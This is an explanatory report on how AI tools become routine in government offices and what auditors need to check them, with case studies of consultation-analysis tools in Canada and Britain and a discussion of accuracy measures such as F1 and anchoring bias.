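# How AI becomes routine in public administration, and what that does to auditing

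## What is routine use of AI in government, and what does an audit of it need?

Government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) for a lot of ordinary paperwork, such as sorting letters, summarising interviews and drafting replies to the public. Many of these tools make no decisions, but they change the material an official sees when making one, and what an auditor, a judge or a member of the public can later find out about how the office reached its result.

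In October 2025, for example, Canada's federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what a new national AI strategy should include. More than 11,300 people and organisations submitted about 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Officials would once have spent months reading them. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department instead used survey software and a pipeline of language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and reported a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses. They then drafted the public summary partly from the pipeline's text, copying some of it directly. Officials working on the strategy can now read that summary instead of the responses.

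ISED also published the responses, so outsiders could check some of its work. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, journalists at the technology news site BetaKit searched the responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The official summary had given no such counts. A keyword search is imprecise, because a word can appear in a sentence that rejects the idea, but anyone can repeat it. The journalists could not repeat the department's own analysis because ISED had not disclosed its prompts or how it measured success. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) examined the 32 expert reports that ISED had summarised by the same method and concluded that the government had softened blunt advice into balanced language. He relied on AI summaries for the comparison, which weakens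 it somewhat, but the expert reports are public, so readers can check his conclusion against them.

### Three roles for AI in an office

An AI tool can make a decision, recommend one, or prepare the material on which a person decides.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a time let software decide to suspend benefit payments, which it did automatically when an algorithm flagged a claim as suspicious. Big Issue reported that a senior official had told MPs the department had dropped the practice. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe a tool that recommends, an early-warning system called SALER for irregularities in public procurement in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point and may override them. Other tools prepare material, such as the Canadian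 pipeline and a tool the English education department planned for answering the public's letters. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* explained that the software finds relevant documents and drafts a reply, and that a member of staff must review the draft before sending it.

Scholars of public administration often sort AI by its role in a decision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that this groups unlike systems together. For example, a tool that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of prose. They prefer to classify systems by technical type, from hand-coded rules to general-purpose and agentic systems. The distinction matters for auditing because an auditor can compare a thousand risk scores with later outcomes, but a paragraph can omit something important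 even if every sentence in it is accurate.

Preparatory tools tend to have the fewest safeguards because officially they make no decisions. DWP runs two of them on about 25,000 scanned letters a day. One labels letters by topic, and the other flags writers who may be at risk, for instance of suicide or domestic violence. In its public entry for the *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, DWP stated that the tools neither make nor influence decisions on benefit entitlement, and it entered "N/A" under "appeals and review". That may be true of entitlement, but if the scanner misses a letter from a person in crisis, that person will not be on the daily list for urgent help and will depend on ordinary casework, which DWP kept going alongside the tools, to pick the letter up.

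### How a model produces a summary

A language model writes a summary one small piece of text at a time. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, based on the instructions, the source text and what it has written so far. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Operators usually let the software select partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so two summaries of the same letter may begin differently. Each later piece depends on the earlier ones, so one summary may mention a condition that the other leaves out. Rewording the instructions or using a new version of the model can have the same effect. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reconstructed a prompt that the British interior ministry had refused to publish and ran it a hundred times to show how the output varied.

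DWP's scanner uses an older model that turns each label into a statement and computes the probability that the letter supports it. Staff set the minimum probability for a label to apply. Such a tool will normally give the same letter the same label each time, but changing the threshold changes who is on the list.

### Routine use

Routine use means using a tool as the ordinary way of doing a task, without deciding each time to use it. A pilot has a limited period or group of users, and somebody must decide afterwards whether to continue. Availability is even further from routine use, because a department can buy every employee a chatbot licence and hardly anyone may use it.

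By this definition, DWP's scanner is in routine use, since it runs on each day's post and nobody chooses to use it for each letter. The education department's drafting tool was still a plan when Schools Week wrote about it. ISED's pipeline handled one consultation, and will be routine only if the department uses it as a matter of course next time. Britain is further along with Consult, a government tool. According to official figures quoted in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours on checks.

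Twelve national audit offices compared their governments' use of AI for the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), published in March by EUROSAI, the European association of such offices. They reported that authorities were moving from pilots to full-scale use without consistently building in ways to monitor and evaluate the results.

### Auditability

An audit is an independent, evidence-based check of something against a stated standard. Auditability is the degree to which an independent person can reconstruct what a system did and test it against such a standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it in much the same way, and add that it depends on the organisation as well as the software: on documentation, access to logs and data that someone can trace. (They borrow from the accounting scholar Michael Power the thought that auditing involves making things auditable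 in the first place.)

People often confuse auditability with transparency, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* criticizes discussions that mix the two. A system is transparent when information about it is available. ISED was fairly transparent, since it named its models and released the responses, but nobody outside ISED can recalculate its 90% figure.

An explanation makes the workings of a system understandable to a person. DWP's scanner gives a reason for each flag, which helps the official who picks up the letter but does not help anyone find letters the scanner missed. An audit does not strictly require an explanation, because an examiner can test a system nobody understands by giving it cases with known answers and counting the errors.

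Performance monitoring is the operator's own ongoing measurement of how well a tool works. The operator chooses the measures, and the EUROSAI auditors found that governments often concentrate on efficiency. An auditor can't tell from the minutes saved per letter whether the office understood the letter, though the figure is useful to a manager.

### What an auditor needs

Suppose a teacher responded to the Canadian consultation. She supported public spending on computing centres provided they ran on renewable power, and she wanted generative AI kept out of classrooms. The pipeline filed her response only under "supports investment in infrastructure". The table lists what an auditor would need to deal with her case. The source record is the original text or recording that a tool sorts or summarises, and a comparison sample is a set of cases that people handled without the tool.

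| What the auditor needs | What it establishes about the teacher's response |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that the system exists | That software sorted the response, so there is something to audit |
| The source record | What she wrote, with the condition and the objection |
| The output | Which theme the tool gave her, and how the summary treats that theme |
| The instructions and model version | Whether the instructions covered conditions and objections, and whether a rerun gives the same label |
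| A standard of correctness | Whether one right theme out of two counts as a success |
| A comparison sample | Whether human readers miss such objections as often |
| Power to have errors corrected | Whether the label and the summary change once she or the auditor has proved the mistake |

The audit trail is the record of inputs, outputs, instructions, model version and human edits that lets someone retrace how a result came about.

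Offices do not reliably supply even the information in the top row. The New South Wales state auditor examined ten agencies, and IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reported that all ten kept a register of their AI, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed.

DWP did better on source records. Every scanned letter has a number that staff can use to find the original. But the software converts handwriting into text and removes personal details before classifying a letter, and DWP deletes the data it used for classification. An auditor with only the original letter and the label would struggle to tell whether the model had misjudged the text or received a garbled version of it. DWP also named the model in its public entry but put "N/A" for the version.

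The standard of correctness matters more than it may seem. If ISED's 90% refers to individual responses, about 6,460 of them could be under the wrong heading without breaching it. A tool could also reach 90% overall while misclassifying every response about a minority concern, if that concern made up less than a tenth of the total. DWP tested its tools on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. It used the same material to adjust the thresholds, so good results on it are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on 25,000 letters a day, though DWP did follow up with daily manual checks once the tools were live.

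Without a comparison sample, an auditor can count a tool's errors but cannot tell whether the office has got better or worse. DWP has another algorithm that flags urgent messages from benefit claimants, and PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) noted that case managers used to flag them by hand, which took over 24 hours. That figure is enough to compare speed, but to learn whether the algorithm overlooks fewer people in danger, someone would have to give staff a batch of messages to flag without it.

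*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only enter queries and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters and calculations. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, data and internal test results. For a tool that summarises letters, the documentation and data probably matter more than the model's internals, since an auditor can check whether the teacher's objection was left out by comparing the letter with its summary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more data and computing power allow more tests and firmer findings. An auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen responses and finds 90 correct can estimate the true rate to within about six percentage points. With 1,000 responses, the margin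 shrinks to about two.

None of this helps if the auditor has no power to demand information. Financial auditors have a legal right to the information they need, but no body has an equivalent mandate for AI, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*. The power to correct errors can also exclude the document used to make the decision. Asylum seekers in Britain can correct the record of their interview, Illingworth writes, but are not allowed to see the AI summary that the decision-maker reads.

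### Who does the examining

Internal quality staff have the most direct access to the evidence. At DWP, an analytics team goes through the scanner's daily list before passing it on. This is a form of human review, in which an official checks AI output before the office uses it. But organisations rarely share the results of internal audits, as Verma and colleagues note, and outsiders trust those results less.

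State audit offices examine government departments from outside and can usually demand documents. They have been preparing to audit AI for some time. The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, written within a year of the 2020 dispute over exam grades set by algorithm, announced a guide that the office had produced with its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany. At the time, the office came across few AI models in its work.

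Regulators enforce particular laws, such as data protection law. Under the European Union's AI Act, independent "notified bodies" also assess certain high-risk systems before they are used. Courts can order a government to stop using a system, but only after somebody sues. Several non-governmental organisations sued over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* recounts that a court in The Hague ruled that the system breached European law.

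Journalists work with what is public or what they can get released, as BetaKit did. The people affected have little access and no staff, but they know what they wrote or said, so they can spot omissions that nobody else would, and sometimes they have lawyers. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* describes a letter threatening legal action on eight possible grounds, which the charity sent partly to find out how DWP uses its tools.

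### Two claims about the record

The central claim to test is that small, separately reasonable steps can leave an office with a system that nobody can fully check or easily reverse. An office tries a tool on a backlog, and staff check everything it produces. They find few errors, so they check less. The office stops running the old method alongside the tool, and eventually the people who knew that method move to other jobs. A sensible manager could defend each step. But earlier steps make it harder to change course later, which is called path dependence, and evidence is lost with each change.

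The rival claim is that software can leave better records than a human reader. A pipeline can log every input, label and edit, whereas an official who reads a thousand letters may leave only a few notes, and nobody can rerun her judgement to check whether it was fair. Goldsmith and Yang similarly argue that AI may make officials' use of discretion more informed and easier to trace. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) goes further and contends that AI-assisted administration can be opened to review, provided governments build a new kind of administrative record, because nobody can currently determine a model's reasons from its internal calculations.

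Both arguments concern what software makes possible, and Goldsmith and Yang describe their paper as primarily conceptual. Which argument holds depends on what offices actually log, how long they keep the records and whom they give access. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2007 Dutch study of subsidy allocation that gives optimists reason for caution. The monitoring software in that study recorded what social workers had decided, but not how much discretion they had used.

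## How does a trial of AI turn into ordinary practice?

Whether software leaves better records than a human reader depends largely on what an office does as the new tool becomes part of its ordinary work. Researchers call this process routinisation, and they were studying it in city government decades before language models existed.

### How a new practice settles in

Robert Yin did the best-known early work, around 1980. *Changing Urban Bureaucracies*, published by the research institute RAND, traces how six kinds of innovation, including police computer systems and computer-assisted teaching, became "standard practice". Yin's team did case studies in 19 American cities and telephoned 90 more.

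Yin looked for ten events in each history and divided them into passages and cycles. A passage is a one-time change in a practice's status, such as a move from grant funding to the city's own budget. A cycle is a recurring event that the practice has to last through, such as the yearly budget round or staff leaving. The more passages and cycles a practice had been through, the more routine Yin considered it.

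Yin also described three stages. In the improvisation stage, enthusiasts keep the practice going. In the expansion stage, it becomes established in particular procedures. In the last stage, which he called disappearance, people continue the practice but no longer think of it as new. *Integrating new practices*, a study of hospital innovations, found a similar progression. Some nurses, for instance, had come to use a technique called teach-back so regularly that it no longer counted as an innovation.

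Suppose a city housing department tries a tool that summarises tenants' letters of complaint. At first a grant pays for it, and one keen caseworker keeps the instructions in her own folder and fixes them when the summaries go wrong. Then the department moves the licence into its regular budget and renews it the following year. Trainers add the tool to the induction course, and the complaints manual tells staff to start with the summary. When the caseworker leaves, her successor learns the job from the manual. A few years later, most of the staff have never handled a complaint any other way, and if an auditor asks whether they use AI, they may well say no.

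In a student paper, *A Critique of Life Histories of Innovation*, Buckstead (1987) fairly objected that Yin used the ten events to define routine use, which leaves it unclear whether they cause it or merely reflect it. Buckstead also complained that Yin had published hardly any of the data from his 109 sites. These objections weaken Yin's scheme more as an explanation than as a list of things to look for, since an auditor can still find and date a budget line or a page in a manual. *A framework and a measurement instrument for sustainability of work practices*, written for long-term care, suggests additional evidence, such as job advertisements that ask for the new skill and performance interviews that cover it.

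The information-systems scholars Randolph Cooper and Robert Zmud proposed a more detailed sequence in 1990, which begins with a search for a tool that fits a problem. The table applies the remaining stages to the housing department.

| Stage | What happens | In the housing department |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The organisation decides to use the tool and commits resources | The director signs for a six-month trial |
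| Adaptation | Staff fit the tool and their procedures to each other | Caseworkers reword the instructions so that summaries mention any illness in the household |
| Acceptance | Staff commit themselves to using it | Most caseworkers open the summary before the letter |
| Routinisation | Use becomes a normal activity | A summary appears on every file without anyone asking for it |
| Infusion | The organisation uses the tool more fully, for higher-level work | Managers rank complaints by their summaries and plan repairs from the ranking |

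Auditors should worry most about the infusion stage. The director approved summaries that a caseworker would read alongside the letter. If a summary doesn't mention a damp bedroom, a caseworker who has the letter may notice, but a manager looking at a ranked list of 400 complaints almost certainly won't.

Offices don't always adopt a tool in the order that stage models describe. *Factors influencing open government data post-adoption in the public sector* places routinisation after acceptance and warns that an organisation that rushes acceptance may never reach routinisation. But staff can accept a free chatbot and use it daily before management has adopted anything. This is consistent with Yin's conclusion that whether the passages and cycles occurred mattered more than their order.

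*Ethnographic study of ICT-supported collaborative work routines in general practice* explains that Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland separate a routine as people would describe it if asked (the "ostensive" side) from what particular people do on a particular day (the "performative" side). The housing department's manual may tell caseworkers to read the summary, check it against the letter, correct it and file it. On a quiet day, a caseworker does all of that. When forty letters are waiting, she opens the letter only if something in the summary looks odd. Both are the same routine, but an auditor who has read only the manual won't know that caseworkers sometimes skip the check.

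### What large AI projects change

In *AI-augmented government transformation*, Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025) asked people who had introduced AI what their organisations had to change. They interviewed 14 informants, mostly IT managers, for at least an hour each about separate projects in ten EU countries. They found the projects through a European Commission database of 1,295 cases of AI in the public sector, about 40% of them in operation. They chose projects that had reached at least the pilot phase and left out simple "plug-and-play" applications such as basic chatbots and translation services.

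In these projects AI created a good deal of work. A manager in Portugal said that the organisation had trained a chatbot every day for 18 to 24 months before it was good enough. The manager's team of 30 people worked on 14 AI applications and spent 65% of their time on maintenance and improvement. A French informant described how officials were trained to label data by hand, which also taught them something about how the algorithm worked. Organisations created new jobs for data specialists and auditors. An informant on a Greek project said that people underestimate how hard it is to bring AI experts together with subject specialists who can judge the output.

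The Finnish informant's organisation reviews its AI once a year. Staff compare the year's outputs with the previous year's for changes in either direction, and assess the legal and ethical risks. This is more than many offices do, and it should show whether a tool has got worse. It may not reveal a mistake the tool has made since the first year, because the previous year's outputs contain the same mistake. The office would need a comparison sample to find it.

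Tangi and colleagues conclude that AI requires deep changes in tasks, structures and culture. Their evidence comes from managers describing their own projects, many of them still at an early stage, and they did not measure whether services improved. They also left out simple projects, which may partly explain why they found that AI requires "transformation". A plug-and-play summariser, for example, may need no dedicated staff or budget. An office that employs 30 people to look after its AI has job titles and a budget, so an auditor can easily find the system. The study is therefore most informative about the projects that are easiest to see.

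### Two offices in Brasília

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two internal control offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District that used the free versions of commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One office handles disciplinary cases for the health department and used AI throughout 2024. The other examines contracts and spending for the economic development department and used it in 2025.

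Gomes argues that the obstacle had been a lack of training. Anybody in the health office could have opened a chatbot in a browser, he writes, but the unit was not using one to work through its backlog. Staff in both offices took a 20-hour course at the government's training school, which covered how models produce text, how to write instructions, and what the law allows. The health office then gave a chatbot ten legal texts to base its answers on. Staff asked it legal questions without including names or case numbers, and added the facts of the case to the draft themselves.

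The team in the economic development office expanded its use of AI in stages. It began with the simplest and most stable tasks and moved to harder ones as it gained confidence, using each good result as the reference for the next application. AI came to be used routinely to condense long documents, correct and standardise texts, and help draft technical reports, which are the unit's main product. From January 2025 the office also built separate assistants for recurring subjects such as procurement, first on Gemini and later on Claude.

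Average processing time in the health office fell from 17.9 days to 14.7. In the other office it halved, from 34 days to 17, while the number of technical reports rose from 66 to 122. Gomes had a stake in these results, as he declares in the paper, because he had proposed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the official report on which the health case rests. He also concedes that he cannot separate the effect of the training from the effects of new leadership and reorganised workflows, which came at the same time. The health office also handled about 10% fewer cases in 2024 than the year before (1,581 against 1,752), which could have shortened processing times on its own.

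None of these figures measures accuracy. The health office's report stated that nobody had reported any problems with AI, but that is reassuring only if somebody was looking for them. The economic development office required the drafter, a supervisor and the signatory to review every document, but the paper does not give the number of errors they caught. The lack of accuracy data matters for the waves because, in Gomes's account, the team moved from one task to the next on the basis of confidence and good results. Staff who are confident in a tool will probably keep using it, but their confidence is poor evidence that the tool can handle the next, harder task.

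The cases also look incomplete when compared with Yin's events. The method entered the official training catalogue, and the second office wrote rules on what staff could submit to AI and when a person had to review the result. But free tools need no budget line, so the yearly budget round gave nobody a reason to ask whether to keep using them. Gomes, who introduced the practice, moved from the health office to the economic development office. His comparison for the health office ends with 2024, so it cannot show whether the practice continued there after he left.

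### Three routes into routine use

In a planned rollout, managers choose a tool, test it and launch it. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested AI for writing first drafts of explanatory notes and, as Stokel-Walker reports, tied the test to concerns about over-reliance and control of data. Britain's Consult also came to officials as a government project. A planned rollout normally has an owner and a starting date, which give an auditor a starting point, but the tool may still not be tested properly. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to guide business owners through local rules. The city launched it without enough testing on those rules, and it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

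Uptake from below starts with staff, for example when a caseworker tries a general chatbot on one difficult letter, finds it useful and tells a colleague. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that general-purpose systems make this easy because an office can use them without having its own AI engineers. Management may notice only later, and then has to choose between forbidding the habit and organising it. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is doing some organising. It provides an internal chatbot and is making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT.

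This route is hard to measure because the European Commission's database counts projects, so it will not include an official who habitually pastes letters into a chatbot. Such use may also leave few records. Gomes's protocol directed staff to use temporary conversations, which the provider keeps only for a limited time and does not use to train its models. This is sensible data protection, but part of the audit trail may be gone by the time an auditor asks for it, unless the office keeps its own copy.

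The third route is through software the office already owns. For example, an update to a housing department's document system might add a "summarise" button above every letter. The department hasn't bought anything new, so there is no tender or pilot. If it assessed the system for legal risks, it did so when the system only stored documents. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that users of general-purpose AI may be tempted to trust the supplier's benchmarks instead of testing the tool on their own task. That temptation must be stronger when the office never chose the tool.

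These routes often overlap. In Gomes's offices, management organised the use of chatbots that any employee could already open. A department might also forbid chatbots and then find that its word processor includes one.

### Why the steps escape review

Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin, who helped develop the typology of AI systems, told Stokel-Walker that governments treat AI as a series of small technical fixes. He called these "patchwork solutions" and saw little systematic thought about their combined effect.

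Offices describe the tools as assistance. Gomes insists that the chatbot was only ever an assistant and that the official who signs a document is responsible for it. That rule is clear and useful, but calling a tool an assistant can exempt it from safeguards meant for decisions, as happened with the British letter scanner. An accurate description may also become misleading over the years. In the housing department, the tool was assistance when a caseworker read its summary next to the letter. Once managers rank repairs by the summaries, the tool helps determine who waits longest for a new boiler, even though its name and its entry in the department's records haven't changed.

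Each step also looks small because people compare it with the one before. Suppose housing staff begin by reading every letter in full, and the department then cuts the share they read by a fifth, five times in a row. Staff end up reading about a third of the letters. A manager who proposed that on the first day would have needed some evidence, but by the fifth cut a manager only has to show that the fourth did no visible harm.

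Finally, approval tends to cover only the pilot. The director approved the tool for repair complaints, on the understanding that staff would check the results. In Feldman and Pentland's terms, she approved the routine as described. When a colleague in another team starts running eviction appeals through the same tool, he can truthfully say the department has approved the tool. He has no form to fill in, because the form was for starting a pilot and the pilot ended long ago.

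This can be avoided. The economic development office in Brasília wrote rules for the continuing use of AI, and the Finnish organisation looks at its systems every year, even if no one has proposed a change.

### The case for going slowly

Small steps are arguably the safest way to introduce AI. An office that starts with low-risk tasks exposes few people to its early mistakes and can stop before it has spent much. The study of open government data lists overly large initial aims among the factors that delay or halt an innovation. Some lessons also come only with use. The Finnish informant said that the organisation would find out about correcting the results of a translation and subtitling tool by hand only once the tool was in production. If so, a longer pilot would not necessarily have helped.

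The argument for learning holds for errors that staff can see. They quickly find out which instructions work and which tasks the tool does badly, and Gomes's account includes many such lessons. They learn much less from errors they can't see. A clumsy sentence annoys the person reading it, who then changes the instructions. But a summary that leaves out a tenant's asthma still reads well, so nobody learns from the omission unless someone checks the letter.

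The argument for early withdrawal is weaker. An Estonian informant told Tangi and colleagues that a team may be 80% of the way through a project before it knows whether it will reach its goal. By then the office may have retrained its staff and rewritten its manual. Governments do sometimes retreat, as Britain's did over automatic benefit suspensions. But a claimant whose money stops knows at once that something has happened and can complain, while a tenant gets no such signal when the tool summarises their letter badly.

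Small steps still seem better than one large launch, provided someone is required to review their combined effect. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes quarterly or twice-yearly reviews that must cover incidents, near misses, model updates and any change in how much the system does on its own. He has not tested the scheme, and quarterly reviews of every minor tool would soon become routine themselves. A housing department could start with a simpler rule that any new use of the AI summaries needs a fresh decision, based on comparing the tool with how staff worked before the trial.

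## How does AI read public consultations, and how accurate is it?

The British government has compared Consult, its AI tool for sorting consultation responses, with human readers several times. Most of the published figures come from tests by the team that built it, the government's Incubator for AI. According to *Consult*, the tool's official web page, departments run around 500 public consultations a year and spend an estimated £20 million analysing them.

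Officials have traditionally read some of the free-text responses to draw up a fixed list of themes, then gone through the rest and assigned each one to one or more themes. This second step is theme mapping, which social researchers call coding. It can take months, and in very large consultations officials sometimes code only a sample.

### How Consult sorts responses

Consult does both tasks with a language model, and officials step in between them. According to *Consult*, the May 2025 public record of the tool from the science and technology department (DSIT), the software first adds background to each question, because a short question may make little sense on its own. The model (GPT-4o at the time) labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then suggests themes for each batch of responses. Further steps merge duplicates and reword any theme that implies approval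 or disapproval. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

Officials then edit the list of themes. Scotland used Consult for a consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and its policy team could add, change, split or combine themes. The team also picked out some less common themes it considered particularly important, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

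Next, the model rereads every response and selects the themes from the final list that apply, giving a reason for its choice. A dashboard shows officials how many responses fall under each theme and lets them open the originals.

An auditor would have a good deal to examine in Consult. The Incubator has published the tool's code, whereas Canada's industry department did not disclose its prompts. An official can also trace a label back to the response. But if a theme is missing from the list, it will also be missing from the counts, however well the model matches responses to themes.

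### Precision, recall and F1

The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it found. Suppose a health authority consults on closing a walk-in clinic. A patient replies that the nearest hospital is an hour away, has long waits and has no interpreter for her mother. A human reviewer marks travel, waiting times and interpreters as themes. The tool marks only travel and waiting times.

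Precision is the share of the tool's labels that are right, which here is two out of two, or 1. Recall is the share of the right labels that the tool found, which is two out of three, or about 0.67. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result for this patient is 0.8. A second patient writes about travel and cost, and the tool marks travel and parking. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 as well. Consult's evaluators average the scores of all the responses, which in this case gives 0.65.

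F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If a tool marked all 20 themes on a list for a response that raised two of them, its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 0.18.

An F1 of 0.8 does not mean that the tool got every label right in 80% of responses. In the example, the average F1 is 0.65 even though the tool got every label right in neither response. F1 also gives every theme the same weight, so the first patient's response would still score 0.8 if the tool had found interpreters and missed travel. The labels counted as correct are the ones the human reviewer chose.

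### What the tests of Consult measured

In the first test, which the Incubator completed in November 2024, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses by theme for each of three questions from a past consultation. A senior adviser decided the correct answers. Consult's themes matched the senior adviser's 62% of the time, and the two advisers' themes did so 70% to 73% of the time. The two advisers matched each other in 62% of cases. On these figures Consult did worse than either adviser, although DSIT judged it comparable to one of them. The measure gave no credit for a partly correct set of themes. The advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made none.

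Consult was first used live on the Scottish consultation, which had six free-text questions and drew 2,207 responses. *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a UK government press release from May 2025, gave an F1 score of 0.76. Officials read every response with Consult's labels in front of them and changed those they thought wrong. The evaluators then counted the edited labels as correct. The officials left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds per response. Most of their changes concerned a small number of themes, which suggests that clearer definitions of those themes might have prevented many errors. The Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a library summary of the evaluation, lists better detection of missing themes among the improvements the evaluation called for.

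In a much larger test, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The sorting took about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. It cost £240, according to another press release, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

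The press release also stated that Consult's labels matched one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool because it had two chances to match. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a smaller gap.

The evaluators compared Consult with people on a sample of responses, but the press release did not give the sample's size. If the experts worked at the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, they could have checked about 3,400 answers in 22 hours. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which only 1,605 came through its own online form. About 48,300 came through campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage. One campaign's 970 responses followed a single template and another's 3,176 used different questions, so the commission considered both separately from its main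 analysis. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, so the test provides little evidence of how well Consult would handle a 40-page submission from a regulator.

### When reviewers start from the tool's labels

The largest comparison comes from DWP's 2025 consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked Consult's labels on the same 1,000 answers to each question. The two reviewers' final labels were identical for 65% of answers, with an F1 score of 0.710. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738 answers. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of these answers, and Consult's F1 score was 0.816.

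The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process because its labels matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' labels matched each other. But that result is likely whenever reviewers start from the tool's labels. Suppose two reviewers check the tool's labels for the same 100 answers, and each correctly changes 20, with no overlap. Each reviewer matches the tool on 80 answers, but the reviewers match each other on only 60. The tool looks more reliable than the reviewers, even though it mislabelled 40 answers and each reviewer left only 20 wrong.

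The two scores also come from different answers, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases. If that feedback made the list of themes clearer, the second phase would have been easier for both the tool and the reviewers.

Reviewers did not always accept Consult's output, however. DWP also used Consult on campaign responses to three questions, two of them about a disability benefit, including one on what losing it would mean for the respondent's life. Two reviewers checked 1,000 answers to each question. Consult scored only about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, one reviewer checked each of 500 answers per question, and Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator found the results encouraging but did not explain the increase. A better list of themes or more lenient reviewers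 could have caused it.

In the main evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so by their standard Consult missed themes about three times as often as it wrongly applied them. Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per answer, which is plausible for a short answer but leaves little time to look for themes the tool missed.

### The Department for Transport's two kinds of test

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, built a similar system, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). It runs Google's Gemini models several times, each time on a reshuffled set of responses, to generate independent lists of themes, then merges them into one list. Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses.

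For theme mapping, CAT applies a label only if most of the models choose it. This majority vote removes some accidental errors. If three models each got 10% of labels wrong, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong on about 3%. But models from the same family probably misread some of the same sentences, such as sarcastic remarks, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

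The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) separates "blind" from "non-blind" tests, and in that respect it is more useful to an auditor than the Consult evaluations. In the blind test, people labelled about 9,100 responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's labels. In the non-blind test, social researchers corrected CAT's labels on 720 responses from live consultations.

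| Theme mapping | Blind test | Non-blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The difference in precision is the most revealing. On average, people who labelled from scratch left out nearly three in ten of the labels that CAT applied, while people who started from CAT's labels removed only about one in 25. This gap is what one would expect if people tend to leave a plausible label alone, a risk known as anchoring bias, which the department acknowledged. Part of the gap must have other causes, since the tests used different questions and the developers had upgraded the system before most of the live ones. The department also pointed out that reviewers in the live test knew the policy area better.

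In the blind test, CAT also drew up a list of themes, which included 124 of the 165 that people had identified (75%). In live use, its list included 90% of the themes on the final list, but officials had made the final list by editing CAT's. These results support the department's decision to have people review the themes every time.

For some questions, the department also compared human coders with each other. CAT generally agreed with a human coder about as well as two human coders agreed with each other, or better. This is good evidence that some of the "errors" are reasonable differences of opinion. The evaluators concluded that a perfect score is often unachievable because experts legitimately disagree about what a response means. Reviewers also found real mistakes, including responses whose sentiment CAT had misread and others in which it had "read too much between the lines".

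An accuracy percentage also depends on how accuracy is measured. In the blind test, CAT's labels agreed with people's 93% of the time, but this counts every theme that both left unmarked as agreement. If a list has 15 themes and a response raises two, a tool that never applied a label would agree with the reviewer on 13 of 15, or 87%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.71. Google advertises accuracy of "up to 90%" for CAT and notes that this draws on "various measures".

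### Does accuracy differ between groups of people?

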